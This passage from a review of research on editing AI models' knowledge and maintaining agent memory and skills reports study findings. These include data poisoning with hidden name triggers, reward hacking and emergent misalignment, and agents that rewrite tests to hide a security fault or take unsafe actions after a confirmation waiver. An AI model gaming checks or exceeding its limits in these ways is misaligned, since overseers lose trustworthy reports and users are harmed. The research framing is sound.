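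| MEMIT with REVIVE | 96 | 85 | 62 |

General ability held up much better too. ENCORE kept Llama 3's average on six standard tests close to the original model's. When Zhang and colleagues combined REVIVE with other editing methods, the edited models kept 86% of their GLUE performance on average. Without REVIVE, performance fell to almost nothing after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and 8,000 with AlphaEdit. REVIVE still helped considerably at 20,000 edits.

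Locality is still poor. The unedited model scores 90 and a guessing model about 50, so scores of 60 and 62 mean that the edits have done most of the possible damage to neighboring facts. If a shop edited new return rules for hundreds of products into its model, the model might answer correctly about those products but wrongly about similar ones whose rules were not edited.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) is designed to protect those other answers directly. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of the new answer and doesn't control what happens to the alternatives. KLOD stops once the new answer reaches a chosen probability, 85% in the main experiments, and keeps the probabilities of the alternatives in roughly the same proportions as before. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, 45% of unrelated predictions were unchanged, compared with 2% for LocFT-BF, a strong fine-tuning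 method. Generalization was lower with KLOD, at 47% compared with 56% for LocFT-BF. When the researchers raised KLOD's target probability to almost 100%, generalization rose to 62%, but the share of unrelated predictions that were unchanged fell to 19%.

Jeong and colleagues also took KLOD to 150,000 edits on ZsRE, an easier test for locality. Edit success was still around 90%, and locality was around 60%, about twice that of LocFT-BF. They trained on all the edits together, in shuffled batches over several passes, although they describe this as sequential editing. Training on the edits together avoids much of the interference between them. In the one-row example, solving for both edits at once gives (1,2), which gets both outputs right. The KLOD result therefore doesn't show what happens when corrections arrive week by week.

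The shop's developer could still use the method by keeping a list of every edit and refitting the original weights to the whole list whenever it changes. She could then withdraw an edit by deleting it from the list. At the 0.37 seconds per edit that Jeong and colleagues report, refitting to 3,000 edits would take about 18 minutes, plus testing time.

Early edits can make later ones work better. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied methods that track the running average and spread of the signals used to compute edits, and use both to rescale each new signal. In runs of up to 20,000 edits, performance collapsed when the researchers removed the rescaling. With rescaling, later edits worked better after the full sequence than when the researchers skipped the first half, because the early edits had improved the estimates of the average and spread. Their proof of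 stability assumes that the edits keep coming from the same distribution and that the signals drift ever more slowly. A shop that edited prices in its model for a year and then began editing safety warnings might break the first assumption.

A developer can also leave the original weights unchanged. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) attaches a searchable memory to one layer and reports overall performance above 0.93 out of 1 after 50,000 sequential edits on ZsRE. There is also a gap in the evidence for larger models, since ENCORE, REVIVE and KLOD all used models with at most 8 billion weights. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports stable results up to 10,000 edits on models of similar size and lists larger models as future work.

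### Whether the scores match real use

Most of these scores come from test conditions that no customer would create. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that models had answered wrongly, edited the right answers into the models, and graded the replies as in an ordinary question-answering test. Six methods averaged 38.5% for single edits to Llama 2 7B, compared with about 96% under the usual evaluation.

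Much of the difference came from two practices in earlier tests. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct words so far and asks the model only for the next one, so an early mistake can't lead to others. The other is cutting off the reply at the length of the correct answer. For example, a model that should have answered "April 1st" wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd", which would have passed if cut off after the date. When the researchers let Llama 3 8B generate text until it stopped on its own, ROME's success rate fell from 95% to 48% and that of FT-M, a fine-tuning method, fell from 100% to 20%. The prompts in these tests contained only the question, and adding task instructions made the drop smaller.

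Results were much worse after 1,000 sequential edits, with realistic success averaging 9% across the methods and three models. FT-M reached 40%. With the corrected version of ROME, models answered about one edited question in a thousand correctly, although this version had scored 80 after 5,000 edits to GPT-J on an easier test that compared two answers. GRACE, which keeps its edits in an added module, had perfect locality but only about 2% success. In a smaller test of retention, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to write five batches of 20 facts into Llama 3. Success on the first batch fell sharply as they added later batches.

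This re-evaluation did not include ENCORE, REVIVE or KLOD. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not apply newer evaluation standards to REVIVE. Jeong and colleagues used teacher forcing for KLOD's main scores, but they also let the edited models write freely and report similar behavior. KLOD therefore has somewhat better evidence of realistic success than the other two when the developer makes all the edits at once.

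### From facts to conduct

Training can also change a model's behavior in situations the training examples never mention. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe several cases in *Homeopathic Learning*. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer questions about birds with names that went out of use after the 1830s, and it took on the manner of a 19th-century person on other subjects. In other work, the same group found that narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned, meaning it acts against what its developers and users want. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions. Ordinary product updates can have such effects too. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o caused the model to flatter its users.

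Dubiński and colleagues found that standard repairs, such as mixing in harmless data or training further on good examples, suppressed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it came back when a prompt resembled the original training material. A developer who tested only with ordinary customer questions could easily conclude that the repair had worked.

Clarke and colleagues found that harmless data can make a hidden problem worse. They trained small models on "poisoned" examples, which came from a source with an unwanted trait and shared a recognizable feature, such as a name in the prompt. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German was given prompts containing a particular name and wrote lists of numbers with no German in them. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added many ordinary number lists whose prompts lacked the name,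 the second model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

A more worrying version used examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task. The poisoned examples included an instruction asking for this behavior, which was meant to stop the model from hacking when the instruction is absent. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When the poisoned examples were a fifth of the data and the rest were the model's own ordinary answers, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed at 4.5%.

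Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the task and the identifying feature always appear together, so training can't separate their effects and tends to link the trait to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the feature as the better predictor. This explanation fits the finding that clean data had the strongest effect when it closely resembled the poisoned data. It doesn't account for why one language model learned the German habit without any clean data once it had seen enough poisoned examples.

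This result is not a general rule, because in earlier studies that Clarke and colleagues review, clean data usually had little effect on the poison, weakened it or confined it to the trigger. Their own experiments used two small language models, mostly with LoRA adapters, and mixed purpose-built poisoned and clean examples in one training set. Clean data in a later training run might not have the same effect, which matters for a product such as Composer that trains on a new batch every few hours. But the study shows that screening each batch separately is not enough. If the shop bought support conversations from a contractor whose transcripts all opened with the same greeting, a bad habit in them might appear only after the developer added her own clean conversations, and then only when a customer used that greeting. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such marks of origin before mixing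 data, but they have not tested this.

There is less evidence on working agents. The clearest example from a live product is still Composer, which learned two unwanted habits because its reward didn't penalize them. Clarke and colleagues also cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which a tendency to cheat passed from one model to another in an agent setting, through data that was not about cheating. Both cases involve training on many examples.

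The knowledge-editing experiments, by contrast, measured answers to questions and scores on standard tests, so they don't show whether an edited model uses tools correctly. Small losses of general ability also matter more over a long task. An agent that must complete 20 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, finishes 82% of its tasks. If repeated edits lower that chance to 98%, it finishes 67%.

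## How external memory becomes stale, distorted or only partly updated

Because weights are hard to correct, developers often keep knowledge that may change in external memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues for this approach. A developer can revise a single record, or keep several versions of it, without altering the model.

The argument has three premises: people can read the records, they can correct a wrong one, and the agent will then act on the correction. Reading and correcting one record is easy, at least while the store is small enough to search. But the agent may go on acting on wrong knowledge for several reasons:

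- Staleness means that the agent still uses an old record. The shop's manager adds a note about the 14-day window, but a search of the memory returns the old summary, which gives 30.
- Drift means that repeated rewriting changes the content. A note that a manager allowed one refund on day 40, because the parcel had arrived late, becomes "late refunds are allowed".
- Incomplete propagation means that someone corrects a record but not the records derived from it. The summary now gives 14 days, but another note still promises a customer that she can return her order until March 28, a date the agent worked out from the 30-day window.

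### Old records that stay in use

When a new fact contradicts an old one, many memory systems mark the old fact as no longer valid and keep it as history. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether agents still use facts marked this way. They loaded five memory systems with an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and passed the retrieved records to an agent that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. They ran nine scenarios ten times each with nine models, including GPT-5.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

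No system enforced the marks in every case. Graphiti returned marked records by default. Zep, which uses the same engine, also returned them but didn't show the mark to the application. Mem0 withheld marked records unless the researchers overrode a setting, but when it had to detect the change from plain text, it added the new policy without retiring the old one. The two systems that returned both policies ranked the old one higher in every scenario, and agents using them took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents saw only the text of each record, without its date or status. Shen and colleagues describe this as the standard way to build such applications.

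Facts often change without anyone saying so directly. For *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which a later remark only implies that an earlier one is no longer true. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions that they have broken a leg. The researchers placed the two conversations in histories of up to 150,000 tokens and tested each scenario in three ways. In the cycling scenario, they asked directly whether the user still cycles to work, made a request that assumes the user does, such as for a bicycle maintenance plan, and made a neutral request, such as for a weekly commute plan.

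The table gives the percentage of correct responses. In each pair, the first figure is for remarks about the same fact, such as a new address, and the second is for remarks about a different fact that affects it, such as the broken leg.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Neutral request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
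| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem with GPT-4o mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem with GPT-4o mini | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Models did worst when the request assumed the old fact. For example, an agent that would correctly answer a direct question about the return period may still accept the outdated figure when a customer writes, "I know I have 30 days, so how do I send this back?"

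LightMem, a memory system, outperformed the four others in the test, which scored between 5% and 8%. For the direct questions and the false assumptions, it retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time, so its failures usually had a cause other than failing to retrieve it. When new information arrived, the closest existing records included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem judged that only 3.3% of those outdated records needed an update. When it judged that no update was needed, it kept both versions.

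Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem to settle the conflict when the new information arrives. A model decides whether each related record should stay current, become history, be replaced or be marked as unknown. This greatly improved CUPMem's answers to direct questions and its resistance to false assumptions, but on neutral requests it still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. All the memory systems ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so their scores partly reflect its weakness. Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one example, the system is supposed to infer that a user who finds a bark scorpion in a boot no longer lives in Portland, though the user might only be traveling.

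### Corrections that stop at the first record

Ding and colleagues observe that memory systems treat replacing a record as a local edit and rarely re-examine what the agent derived from it. *MEME* (2026) measures the consequences with 100 invented histories of about 35,000 tokens each, covering personal life and software projects. Two of its six tasks concern facts that depend on other facts:

- In a cascade task, the history contains a rule for working out the new value. If the shop sends a reminder one week before the return window closes, changing the window from 30 days to 14 moves the reminder from day 23 to day 7.
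- In an absence task, no rule gives the new value, so the correct answer is that it is uncertain. A warehouse schedule planned around the 30-day window would be an example.

The researchers tested Mem0, Graphiti, two plain search methods and two agents that keep text files, all with GPT-4.1 mini. On the cascade and absence tasks, a system earned credit only if it also answered correctly before the change. Average accuracy was 3% on cascade and 2% on absence, compared with 62% on recalling a stated fact word for word. Ding and colleagues report 1% for absence, but the current version of *MEME* leaves out ten mislabeled absence questions.

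Memory systems account for only part of these failures. GPT-4.1 mini also scored 3% on both tasks when it had the whole history in its context window and no memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5% and 34% under the same conditions. Cascade scores stayed near zero with either more retrieved records or automatically rewritten system instructions. For two systems that had retrieved the change but not used it, a prompt that guided the model through the dependency raised cascade scores to 34% and 12%, but that prompt supplies the reasoning that the task is meant to test.

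Claude Opus 4.7 maintaining a single text file scored highest, with 32% on cascade and 60% on absence in a subset of 20 histories. When Opus stored a fact, it also noted what the fact depended on, and when a change arrived, it looked for those notes and rewrote the dependent facts. This cost about 23 times as much as using GPT-4.1 mini, and accuracy on listing a fact's earlier values fell from 70% to 20%. Opus barely improved results with Mem0 or Graphiti, because they break text into small facts and lose the wording about dependence.

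Outdated records are harder to identify when a longer chain of dependence links them to the change. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) scores how well systems identify the records that a change should invalidate, penalizing both missed records and wrongly withdrawn ones. Mem0 scored 65 out of 100 for records one step from the change, 47 at two steps and 31 at three or more. StateGraph, the method the paper proposes, scored 83, 79 and 75 at the same distances. Each distance had only 10 to 15 cases, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

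Withdrawing everything connected to a bad record would also be a mistake, because some conclusions may have other support. Suppose the shop's agent has noted, from a supplier's bulletin and a dozen customer complaints, that a certain kettle often arrives broken. If the supplier withdraws the bulletin, the complaints still support the note. *RECON* (2026) tests whether agents can distinguish conclusions that still have support from those that don't.

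*Keep Your Receipts* (2026) proposes a way to decide automatically which derived items should stay in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, after a source is retracted. After a real retraction, ordinary cleanup reduced the share of queries affected by retracted material only from 32.2% to 28.0%. Most of the damage was in summaries and inferred links that didn't mention the retracted source. The proposed method attaches a "receipt" to each derived item, listing every set of evidence that would be enough by itself to support it. The item stays as long as one complete set remains. Since a language model writes the receipts, an audit removes the cited evidence and checks whether the model still produces the same item.

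### Content that changes as the agent rewrites it

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) warns that memory consolidation can lose unusual events and exceptions. In a shop, these exceptions are often the cases where a wrong refund costs the most.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that repeated updates can make an agent's memory less useful. In a simulated web shop, an agent using GPT-5.4 mini completed 64% of its tasks with a memory built from 8 examples, but only 20% with one built from 128. It also completed 20% with no memory. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes below the score without memory.

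To rule out bad experience as the cause, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it had solved without memory and had it consolidate them. When it updated the memory after every puzzle, its accuracy on those puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. When it consolidated all the solutions together, its accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds, so selecting puzzles the model had already solved can't explain the drop.

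Stronger agents with full control over their memory showed a similar pattern. The table gives accuracy in percent on a stream of such puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models declined from their peak, but only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished below their starting level. Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited from its memory at the end.

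Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. After 400 steps, accuracy was 43.2% with ordinary rewriting, 50.0% when the model could only add entries, and 64.0% when it could add and delete but not edit. Accuracy was 70.0% when the model could only add entries and couldn't see the earlier ones, which kept old mistakes from influencing new lessons. Keeping the raw records without consolidating them gave 76.6%. Rewriting therefore caused much of the loss in accuracy, but the model also lost some information when it first summarized the records.

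Consolidation can still work. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) trains a model to consolidate memories between tasks. In a test with one consolidation pass, agents using its memories completed 72.7% of tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, compared with 70.1% for the best alternative. They also did best in a test where memory kept changing. Some of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested also beat raw records in a few combinations of model and task. The evidence against rewriting memory after every interaction is much stronger than the evidence against summarizing at all.

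A summary can also prevent later correction. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an order for 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which comes to $46. A model that wrongly takes the pens to cost $27 altogether records a total of $55. If its note keeps the total but drops the items, the model can't use a later message that the price of the pens was wrong, because it has nothing to recalculate from.

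Kwon compared notes of this kind with notes of the same length that kept the items and dropped the total. With the items missing, four of eight models confidently repeated the wrong total, though they would have declined to answer without a note. The OpenAI and Anthropic models tested usually declined in both cases. But when these models had to fill in a field, as many software tools require, they entered the wrong value from the note 72% to 100% of the time. They never did so with an empty memory. A refund tool with a required amount field could therefore pay the wrong amount because of a bad summary.

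Kwon found similar results on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. When a note had lost its source, a correction led to the right action at most 14% of the time, regardless of model size. When the note kept its source, the rate was between 60% and 100%. When agents could pass the case to a person, the leading models did so, and took the wrong action in no more than 7% of cases. Without that option, three of the four leading models took the wrong action, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused.

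These corrections identified the mistake but didn't give the right answer. A manager who writes "the window is 14 days" does give the answer, so this problem mostly affects totals, deadlines and other results that the agent has to work out.

### Dates, sources and checks

Validity dates and supersession address staleness. The shop keeps both records instead of overwriting "30 days" with "14 days", gives each a start and end date, and links the new one to the one it replaces. The old record is worth keeping because it may still be true as history even if it is false as current guidance (*MRMS*, 2026). The shop may need it for customers who bought under the old terms. *MemTX* (2026) adds links from each record to those that the agent derived from it, and separates storing an observation from accepting it as a belief and acting on it. In its running example, an agent looks up an order and provisionally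 records that the order qualifies for a refund.

Dates help only if the software checks them when it reads a record. Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and its memory and withholds records that have expired or that conflict with their replacement. The guard works when the memory system exposes a record's status or when the record and its replacement give incompatible values. It couldn't catch the promise of March 28, which has no end date and doesn't mention a window.

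Keeping the source beside each summary lets the agent recalculate a conclusion. Kwon tested one added instruction, which told the model to keep the source and drop whatever it could recalculate from it. Kwon found that this restored correct answers in 49% to 88% of cases when a weak model wrote the notes, and in all cases when a leading model did. The method suits short, identifiable sources such as a list of items. If the source is too long for the note, part of it may be missing without the agent being able to tell, unless the note also records whether it contains the complete source.

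Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, use a small example to show the harm done by losing a source and by correcting too broadly. An agent must predict whether project A is complete, whether project B has a valid receipt, and whether a joint release can go ahead, which requires both. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. A mistake about either project carries a penalty of 1/4, and a mistake about the release carries a penalty of 1/2.

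- With no memory, the agent's best guesses have an expected cost of 1/8 for each project and 1/8 for the release, or 3/8 in total.
- If its memory keeps only the status of project A, the expected cost is 1/4.
- If it then reads B's receipt in the archive, the cost is zero.
- If the receipt later becomes invalid, changing only B's status keeps the cost at zero. Resetting both projects costs 1/8, because half the time A was complete and the agent repeats finished work.

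Archives take time to search, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that privacy violations were more common in designs that searched widely through old records. Every retained source is also another copy to find when a customer asks for deletion.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines several safeguards in a design called SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory). Before the agent consolidates anything, the software would check the proposed change for consistency, its age and who may access it. In the shop, such a check could compare "late refunds are allowed" with the official policy and reject the claim. SSGM is a conceptual design, and the paper offers formal analysis but no test results. The check also needs a trusted reference. If nobody has updated the policy file, the check will reject correct new records and approve outdated ones.

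Time-based decay gives older records less weight. SSGM uses this formula:

w(Δτ) = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

Here w is the record's weight, Δτ the time since the agent last retrieved it, η the time scale, and κ the shape of the decline. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, a record's weight is 0.37 after 30 days without retrieval and 0.05 after 90. If κ is 2, the weight falls more slowly at first and faster later. SSGM archives or removes a record whose weight drops below a threshold.

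This formula measures how long a record has gone unused, not whether it is out of date. The shop's agent looks up the refund window every day, which resets the decay on the old 30-day record and keeps its weight close to 1. Instructions for a rare product recall lose weight even though they are still correct. In the StateGraph experiment, adding time decay to ordinary search raised the overall score only from 13 to 16 out of 100. A record that fades completely from search results may also remain in storage, so decay doesn't satisfy a deletion request.

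### Whether correct records make a correct memory

The shop could have three well-formed records, each with a date and a source, that together make the agent contradict itself. Orogat and Mansour (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, argue that the problem lies in managing records singly. An ordinary database lets software create, read, update and delete each record. In their view, the correctness of an agent's memory depends on how the whole store changes over time, and they set six conditions for it:

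1. A query returns the latest value as current.
2. No update leaves a replaced value in force.
3. A change to one item triggers a review of every item linked to it as dependent.
4. Revision and forgetting preserve the record of where an item came from.
5. Active memory stays within a size limit, and archived items remain recoverable.
6. Every time the agent reads an item, that item becomes more important and less likely to fade.

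Orogat and Mansour then argue that operations on single records can't meet these conditions. If a store only appends new values, both return windows have equal status and nothing in the store selects the right one. If the links between records don't show which depend on which, a change can't trigger the right reviews. An operation that only reads can't raise an item's importance. They describe these points as "structural claims, not theorems".

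The argument depends heavily on which conditions are chosen. Read-only retrieval fails the sixth condition by definition, and a developer could reasonably reject that condition because it protects a popular but outdated record, just as SSGM's formula does. The argument also assumes that the guarantees must come from the database itself. Developers can add dependency links and checks in software above an ordinary database, and Orogat and Mansour's own prototype, MemState, does this with an existing graph database. They present MemState to show that the design is feasible and leave a measured comparison with Mem0 and Zep to future work.

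Even a system that met all six conditions could give wrong answers. The third condition covers only recorded links, so if the agent never linked the promise of March 28 to the return window, changing the window wouldn't trigger a review of the promise. MemState also reviews dependent items in the background, so the agent could read one before its review is finished. Editing records correctly one at a time is still not enough to make the whole memory correct.

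### External memory compared with weight updates

Few studies directly compare storing knowledge in external memory with storing it in model weights over long use. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* compares them in detail, but largely by argument, and its curves of performance against experience are synthetic illustrations. It describes a kind of forgetting specific to external memory, in which an old record in a growing store may survive intact but rank too low in searches for the agent to find it. A model can use knowledge in its weights without a search, and may apply it to new cases.

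Separate experiments allow a rough comparison between editing a model and using external memory for simple facts. In the realistic test by Yang and colleagues, models gave the new answer only 9% of the time on average after 1,000 edits. In MEME, two plain search methods recalled stated facts word for word 96% and 100% of the time. MEME's histories were short and contained far fewer than 1,000 facts, so the gap would probably be smaller in a large store. The comparison still favors external memory for a simple fact such as a return window.

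External memory is no better than model weights at carrying a change through to the facts that depend on it. MEME compares its cascade task to a known problem in knowledge editing, where changing one fact in the weights often leaves related answers unchanged. Moving the shop's policies into the weights would therefore not solve this problem, and it would make the remaining errors harder to find.

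A fair test would give identical agents the same months of work and the same corrections, then update one agent's memory and another's weights. A third agent would be reset after each task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends this control to separate what an agent has learned from what its model could already do. The test should also include an attempt at repair. When GPT-5.4 built its memory from all the puzzle solutions in one pass, it avoided the damage that came from updating after each one. A shop can rebuild a distorted summary in the same way only if it has kept the original tickets.

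## How stored procedures come to conflict with each other and with the world

Correcting a record changes what an agent reads, but the agent may still act on a stored procedure that nobody has corrected. A fact, such as the length of the return window, describes how things are. A preference describes what someone wants, and an instruction such as "ask a manager before refunding more than $200" sets a goal or a limit. A stored procedure contains the steps themselves, such as finding the order, checking its age, calling the payment tool and emailing the customer. Ding and colleagues sort saved items by how they can affect an agent's behavior, from evidence and preferences through policies to skills and commitments that the agent can carry out. A skill file often mixes several of these, but the distinction matters because an error in a procedure can send the wrong payment, while an error in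 a fact may only produce a wrong statement that the customer can question.

### Where procedures come from

People write many procedures by hand. A common format is a text file called SKILL.md, with the skill's name and other details at the top and the steps below. Many agents see only a short description of each skill until they load it. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) notes that these descriptions may affect an agent's work even if it never loads the skill, so an outdated description could do harm by itself.

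Agents also derive procedures from their own work. The Memp system turns records of past runs into detailed steps and more general scripts, then adds, changes or deletes them as results come in. Other agents save a rule when a user corrects them, or write small tools and keep them for later.

These procedures help on average. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, built a set of 382 workplace tasks covering six technology jobs and 22 skills. In their simplest test, a model received the task with or without a skill in its prompt, and had no tools or second attempts. When the better of a human-written and a model-written version was used, skills raised the share of tasks that models fully completed by 2.8 percentage points on average. But GPT-5.4 Mini completed 60% of the infrastructure tasks without a skill, 49% with the model-written skills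 and 44% with the human-written ones. So a procedure can make an agent worse even when it contains no obvious mistake.

### Four ways a procedure can be wrong

The table gives four kinds of inconsistency, each with a case from the shop.

| Inconsistency | Refund case | What a check must compare |
|---|---|---|
| Two procedures disagree | The refund procedure pays at once. The warehouse's returns procedure pays only after staff have inspected the item. | The procedures with each other |
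| A procedure disagrees with a current fact | The manager has cut the window to 14 days, but the procedure pays until day 30. | The procedure with the current policy |
| An assumption about a tool or website no longer holds | The payment service starts counting in cents. The procedure still sends "40" for a $40 refund, so the customer gets 40 cents. | The procedure with the live service |
| The agent applies a procedure outside the situation it was learned in | The agent learned to refund broken kettles without asking for them back, and now does the same for unwanted coats. | The new case with the cases the procedure came from |

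A developer can read the library to find procedures that conflict with each other. The other checks require information from outside the library, and a procedure that the agent applies in the wrong situation may contain no error.

Stored procedures often conflict because the people who correct an agent disagree. *Decision Context* (2026) points out that different people correct the same behavior in different ways, and that a rule that contradicts existing behavior, or fires on a case it doesn't fit, can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. The manager may tell the shop's agent to refund quickly, while the head of the warehouse tells it to wait for an inspection. If the agent always follows the latest correction, how quickly it refunds will depend on who corrected it last.

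### When the tool or website changes

A correct procedure can fail when its surroundings change, even if no one edits it. *SoK* (February 2026), a review of agent skills, found that current systems largely lacked any way to detect such changes in advance. It also warned that an attacker could exploit this gap by altering a skill's surroundings without changing the skill itself.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, treat this problem as a broken contract between a skill and its environment. The contract lists what must stay true for the skill to work, such as the address of a payment service or the version of a software package. Their system, SkillGuard, works in four steps:

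1. Pattern matching finds explicit mentions of addresses, versions, settings and the like.
2. A language model adds assumptions that the text only implies. It labels each item "operational" if the skill relies on it, or "incidental" if it appears only in something like a comment or an example.
3. The software compares the operational items with a list of known changes or with live sources, such as public registries of software packages.
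4. If an item fails, a language model receives the affected passage and repairs it.

The labels matter because most software changes are harmless to any given skill. Moving the payment service from version 2 to version 3 doesn't affect the refund skill if only a comment mentions version 2, but the next refund may fail if one of the skill's steps calls the version 2 address.

Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 281 changes that broke a skill's contract and 599 harmless cases. A simpler checker, which probed every address and version it found, raised false alarms in 40% of the harmless cases, while SkillGuard raised none. When the researchers supplied the old and new values, SkillGuard caught 76% of the harmful changes with the best of five language models and 24% with the worst.

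The researchers also ran SkillGuard on 49 real programming skills, using only live sources. They had already established that 22 contained at least one outdated assumption. SkillGuard flagged 12 of the 22. It also flagged two skills the researchers had labeled up to date, and a later review found that both flags were right. Developers can therefore rely more on a warning from SkillGuard than on the absence of one.

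A precise warning also makes repair easier. When the researchers told a model only that a skill was out of date, it fixed 10% of cases in one attempt, compared with 78% when it received the failed contract. With a plain description of the change, it fixed 60%, which was not statistically different from 78% in this sample. A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the file and the old one had gone, so these figures don't show that the repaired skills ran correctly. SkillGuard did worst on changes to how a program logs in, repairing none of three examples. It could also miss the shop's switch from dollars to cents if the address and field names stayed the same, because the fault would show only when the agent made a payment.

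### Procedures used outside the situation they came from

Belikova and colleagues let a skill for handling PDF files develop separately through the work of project managers and data scientists. Each version improved results in its own job, by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists. When the researchers swapped the versions, results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly needed summaries for executives, while data scientists needed to extract data. The study covered one skill and two jobs, but a shop could easily make the same mistake by giving its wholesale team a refund procedure that the agent learned from retail customers.

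Other experiments found less harm. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) swapped skill libraries between two question-answering tasks that call for the same kind of reasoning, and agents did at least as well with the other task's library as with an empty one. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), the Hermes agent completed 37% of tasks without skills, 52% with a library written by one other agent, and 37% with a library written by a second. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* found that skills usually remained useful after a change of model or surrounding software, but that some kinds of knowledge transferred only between closely matched tasks. Transfer seems to depend mainly on how well a skill is written and how specific it is to its original setting.

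A procedure can run without errors and still transfer poorly. In *SkillCraft* (2026), saved skills typically ran successfully 97% to 100% of the time when agents reused them on easier or harder versions of a task. The shop's old refund procedure would also run without errors on day 20.

Agents can misapply their own procedures in more serious ways. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten software jobs in which the program was correct and the right fix was to update its outdated test. The agents kept notes, often in the form of a rule to update the test whenever it disagreed with the program. In 50 new cases, the test was right, the program had a broken safeguard, and the agent couldn't edit the program. The correct response was to leave the failing test alone and report the problem.

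In 82% of attempts with its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% without notes. In one case, the faulty program gave administrator rights to users with an unknown role. Across the five Claude models in this experiment, agents with notes hid that fault in 33 of 60 attempts, and 30 of the altered tests asserted that such a user may delete data. Those tests would fail if the program were later repaired.

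Sonnet 5 hid the fault in only 1% of attempts when it had transcripts of the earlier jobs instead of its notes, so much of the harm came from condensing experience into a rule that left out its conditions. Liang and colleagues model this with an action that is right in the original situation, c₀, and harmful in any other. An agent that exactly follows a note containing this condition never does harm. If the note omits the condition, the agent does harm with probability P(x ≠ c₀), the chance that a new situation x differs from the original. If 70% of the shop's refund requests don't involve a broken item, the rule "refund without asking for the item back" is wrong for those requests, although it still works for broken items.

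Keeping the conditions doesn't always solve the problem, because an agent can also overgeneralize from a complete record. In another experiment, users told agents during minor coding chores to stop asking for confirmation. On simulated high-stakes tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of attempts with its notes, compared with less than 1% without memory. On tasks where the agent worked through a batch of already reviewed decisions, transcripts were at least about as harmful as notes for three of five models. The researchers designed these scenarios to provoke failures, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary work.

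### Corrections that the agent remembers and breaks

Developers hope that a user's correction will change how an agent works from then on. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TellOnce* with real corrections from long sessions with coding agents, such as a request to delete temporary files before finishing. They wrote 19 new tasks with 29 checks, left the relevant preference out of each task, and varied how six models could learn about it.

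| What the agent had besides the task | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Memories that Mem0 retrieved | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on its work | 70.1% |

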